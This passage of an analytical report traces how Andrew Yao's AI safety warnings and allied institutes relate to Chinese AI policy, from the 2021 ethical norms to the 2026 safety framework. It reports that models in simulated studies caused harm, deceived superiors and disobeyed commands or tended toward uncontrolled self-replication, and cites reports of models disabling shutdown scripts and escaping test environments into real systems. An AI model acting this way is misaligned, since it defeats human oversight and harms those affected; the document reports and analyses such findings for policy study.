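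Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers suspected that catastrophic behaviour could arise when these aims conflict. An agent in a simulated war, for example, may be able to complete its mission only by doing enormous harm, and may then have to report its action to a superior. They ran 14,400 simulations across 12 models and recorded whether the agent took the harmful action and whether it deceived anyone afterwards.

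Some models caused harm, covered it up, and disobeyed explicit instructions or a superior's command, so forbidding an action did not reliably prevent it. Models with stronger reasoning posed a greater risk, which is the most troubling result for developers who hope that better reasoning alone will make systems safer.

The study shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in real use. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out conflicts between aims, and a model may act differently when its decisions have real effects. The 12 models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable systems, so we cannot infer from the results how today's models would behave.

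Yao is not among the paper's four authors, but its senior author, Xu Wei, is vice dean of Yao's Tsinghua institute, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute also contributed. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, published the paper in July 2025. CnAISDA's website also lists Xu among its leading figures, so he links Yao's research staff to CnAISDA.

The institutes' more recent work is harder to assess. At the 2026 workshop, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automated evaluation, in which software does some of the testing of frontier models. Tsinghua University gives no results and does not name a paper or benchmark. Yao's call for reproducible evaluations applies to this work too, because outsiders need the tests and data to check it.

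Other Chinese groups have published more detail. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models in two situations that might lead an agent to copy itself: a surge in demand on its system and a cut in its computing resources. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which bears directly on the first of the red lines Yao signed in Beijing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Zeng's Beijing institute, proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks, and none of its 21 authors lists a Tsinghua affiliation. Yao's institutes are therefore one of several centres of Chinese safety research, and he cannot be credited with the growth of the whole field.

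Yao's College of AI has also had direct contact with the organizers of IDAIS. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, the chief executive of the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation there for a seminar on AI safety with Yao and other experts. Tsinghua University's one-sentence account of the visit gives no agenda or outcome. The visitors may have discussed the London meeting, which took place a month later, but there is no record that they did.

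### Concordia AI

Much of what English-speaking readers know about these groups comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, discussed China's approach to AI in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Concordia publishes a newsletter covering Chinese policy, technical papers and expert opinion on AI safety, as well as longer reports, including a 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*.

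Concordia takes part in the work it reports on. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks and an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. A year later, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia released the second version of a platform for monitoring such risks. The newsletter is therefore the work of a well-informed participant with an interest in the growth of Chinese AI safety.

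Concordia AI's forums bring together many of the people Yao works with. At WAIC in July 2024, it hosted Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin. Its 2026 forum there included Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In December 2023, it chaired a session on frontier AI at a conference that Tsinghua organized with a Hong Kong university. It ended the session by releasing a draft report on good safety practice for developers, written with I-AIIG and two other research centres.

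The documented links between Concordia and Yao are looser. Its newsletter has covered his Paris keynote and the *Nuclear Deployed* study, and its staff attended the 2024 WAIC opening ceremony, where he warned that humanity could be eliminated. Yao was a senior adviser to the interim international report on AI safety, and Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, was in its writing group. The draft report with I-AIIG is an indirect link, since Yao chairs that institute's academic committee.

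Concordia AI publicizes Yao's warnings and works with some of his allies, but there is no public evidence that it has a formal tie to him, such as a post for Yao at Concordia, funding from his institutes or a jointly written paper.

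## How far the warnings reached Chinese policy

Official Chinese documents now describe several of the dangers that Yao and his fellow scientists warn about, including AI systems that copy themselves, deceive their testers and escape human control. Officials adopted this language over five years. Yao may have contributed to the change, but for most steps in that process, the only known connection with him is timing.

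### From the 2021 norms to the Third Plenum

The official demand for human control of AI predates Yao's best-known warnings, which began in 2023. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, published six ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy debate, but cautions that non-binding norms from a single ministry did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

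Over the next year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued the country's first binding rules on AI in two regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes. Providers had to evaluate the *anquan* of their algorithms, but the regulator wanted these evaluations to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights.

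On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. It gave the leadership's backing to human control of AI, in wording close to that of the 2021 norms. The first IDAIS meeting opened in Oxfordshire the same day, so the scientists' joint statement cannot have prompted the initiative. About two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, attended the Bletchley Park summit, where China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration focused on the risks of frontier AI but placed no new requirements on its signatories.

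The party's own programme is better evidence of its priorities than a declaration for foreign audiences. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests that a more literal translation would refer to supervision and regulation.

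The word *anquan* is again ambiguous, but the position of the clause narrows its meaning. The clause comes in a passage on disasters and public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but he is less sure which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

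### Loss of control in official texts

On 9 September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the internet regulator's guidance. It contained China's first explicit official scenario of a future loss of control over AI, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee could not rule out that AI would one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In the second version, a year later, the committee added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

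Between the two versions, the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, on 25 February 2025, according to Concordia AI. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China", Xi presented AI safety as a critical part of national security. In April the Politburo held a session on AI, where Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture and Xi called for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

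On 24 December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, endorsed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments from an industry alliance. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow more outside oversight and research the safety of AI agents and robots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works closely with the alliance, asked them to report on their progress by 15 March.

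Xi's WAIC speech in July 2026 was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum. He had spoken of loss of control that January, when the Politburo discussed future technologies in general. In the July speech, he also repeated the principle from 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted his call for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response.

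TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that improve themselves, and urges vigilance in case AI's progress outruns human foresight and control. It lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions, and mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or broke out of test environments into real systems. These passages come close to the concern with deception in the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Shanghai. But the paragraph that calls for shared norms on catastrophic risk also makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

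### Guidance and binding rules

The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that companies do not have to follow it, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them. Voluntary guidance can therefore carry more weight in China than its legal status suggests.

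In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued more detailed guidelines on AI agents. They said developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A general AI law is further off. In March 2025 the standing committee of China's legislature promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up such research.

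China has many binding rules on AI, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world. They began as a way to control information. Regulators have since extended them to labels on AI-generated content and to companion chatbots, and safeguards for agents are now emerging. In Oxford, Yao and others proposed registration for highly capable models. Chinese regulators could pursue that aim by adding tests for dangerous capabilities to their existing system.

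Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. But in July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie AI products, were still modest. Neither Sheehan nor Lu mentions a binding rule that would make companies stop training a dangerous model or spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Yao and his co-signatories wanted.

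### What connects these steps to Yao

Evidence that Yao influenced a policy might be a citation, a shared author, an advisory post or a record of a meeting. Few of the main policy steps have any of these.

| Date | Step | Known link to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | Xue Lan, later Yao's co-author, chaired the committee |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Timing alone |
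| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Timing alone |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Timing alone |
| September 2024 | First safety framework | Experts quoted an IDAIS meeting when interpreting it |
| December 2024 | Commitments by 17 companies | Yao attended the launch of an extended version in 2025 |
| February and April 2025 | Politburo sessions | None known |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | Timing alone |
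| September 2026 | Third safety framework | None known |

The clearest trace of the warnings is in a commentary on the first safety framework. Four groups of experts interpreted the framework in *China Information Security*, a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. According to Concordia AI, the group from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from the IDAIS meeting in Venice. The group also wrote that AI could make cyber and biological threats worse.

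This shows that a statement Yao signed reached security experts outside his circle, who thought it worth quoting to Chinese officials and specialists. Concordia AI goes further, concluding that international exchanges inform the views even of Chinese experts who take no part in them. But the commentary is not evidence of how TC260 wrote the framework, because the committee released the framework the day after the Venice meeting ended. Concordia AI also does not report that the experts named Yao, one of many signatories.

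Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), a Chinese translation of the *Science* paper that Yao co-wrote, came out on 27 May, more than three months before the framework, so it could have reached the drafters in time. Both texts describe AI systems that acquire resources and copy themselves. But other researchers had described such behaviour for years, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the committee took the idea from this paper.

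In July 2025, CnAISDA held a session at WAIC where several institutions, including Tsinghua, released a version of the company commitments that added the prevention of frontier risks. Yao's link to the commitments is that he attended this session. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) lists him among those present and credits the president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology with leading the release.

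The dialogues may have had more effect on one company, Zhipu AI. Its chief executive signed the red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged Zhipu to join, or the company may already have wanted to take part in international safety efforts.

Xinhua's announcement of the third framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two bodies that helped draft the framework: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the internet regulator. Yao leads neither. Xinhua does not name the other research institutes and companies that took part, so one of Yao's could have been among them.

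### Other explanations

Yao was one of several senior scientists who raised these risks, and others had better access to the leadership. In 2021 Wen Gao co-wrote a paper on AGI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao sits on high-level advisory bodies and has lectured the Politburo on AI. Huang Tiejun, who then led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, spoke publicly about AI safety in 2023. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes much of China's technical safety research, as well as policy papers. When so many experts say similar things, nobody can tell from an official text which of them its drafters listened to.

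Diplomatic aims explain some of China's AI safety policy without any influence from scientists. Officials have often worried that other countries would write the rules for AI without China, and Sheehan notes that signing the Bletchley Declaration kept Beijing in international discussions whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's concern about AI risks. Singer and colleagues argue that the same motive fits the launch of CnAISDA. It fits the domestic emergency plan and the technical standards less well, because these do little to give China a say in international rules.

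China's progress in AI is another possible cause. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy cycles between control and growth, depending on how China judges its own technology and economy. Lu similarly argues that officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and have more reason to address it now that these models are approaching the frontier. This helps explain why Xi spoke out in 2026, but not why loss of control appeared in the framework in 2024, when China's leaders still feared falling further behind the United States.

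By 2026, incidents also provided evidence of the risk. In July of that year, agents from OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. The third framework relies on such reports in describing unexpected behaviour. Regulators who read them needed a scientist less to persuade them that the risk was real.

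### A divided elite

Observers disagree about what the official language means. Sheehan gives scientists an important role, saying that they warned first and the party and government then issued clearer and stronger statements. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argues that AI safety in China primarily means political control. A September 2026 essay by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, gives some support to this view. It lists six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The wording of the Third Plenum supports Sheehan, since the party kept AI safety separate from content control. Both meanings are probably present, and the balance differs between ministries and documents.

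Arcesati and Lu are cautious about Xi's speech for different reasons. Arcesati points out that "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" is one hint of a deeper concern, because inherent risks could include flaws in how developers design a model. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" but does not know whether action will follow.

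Lu also mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Yao signed, but does not name him. Lu argues that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have a greater incentive to show foreign audiences that they share the concerns of people like the call's signatories. If so, Yao's signature may matter more as part of an international consensus that Beijing wants to be seen to respect than as advice to Beijing.

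*The Economist* described China's elite as divided over AI risk in August 2024, and it was still divided two years later. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, argued that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Others trust the state to deal with a dangerous system. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026, first published in *The New York Times*) suggests that Beijing could shut the system down, black out the internet and detain those responsible. That would work only if officials noticed the danger in time, which a deceptive model could prevent.

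Beijing has resisted most firmly when Americans have asked for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to slow AI development and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Chinese experts told the state-run *Global Times* that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Because Amodei made the two demands together, Chinese readers could easily see his call for safety as a way to protect an American lead.

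Gao took a similar line in December 2026, at a Hong Kong forum that Tsinghua helped to organize. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. He had written about catastrophe five years earlier, so he evidently knows the argument for restraint. In 2025 Yao signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but official policy on this question is much closer to Gao's position.
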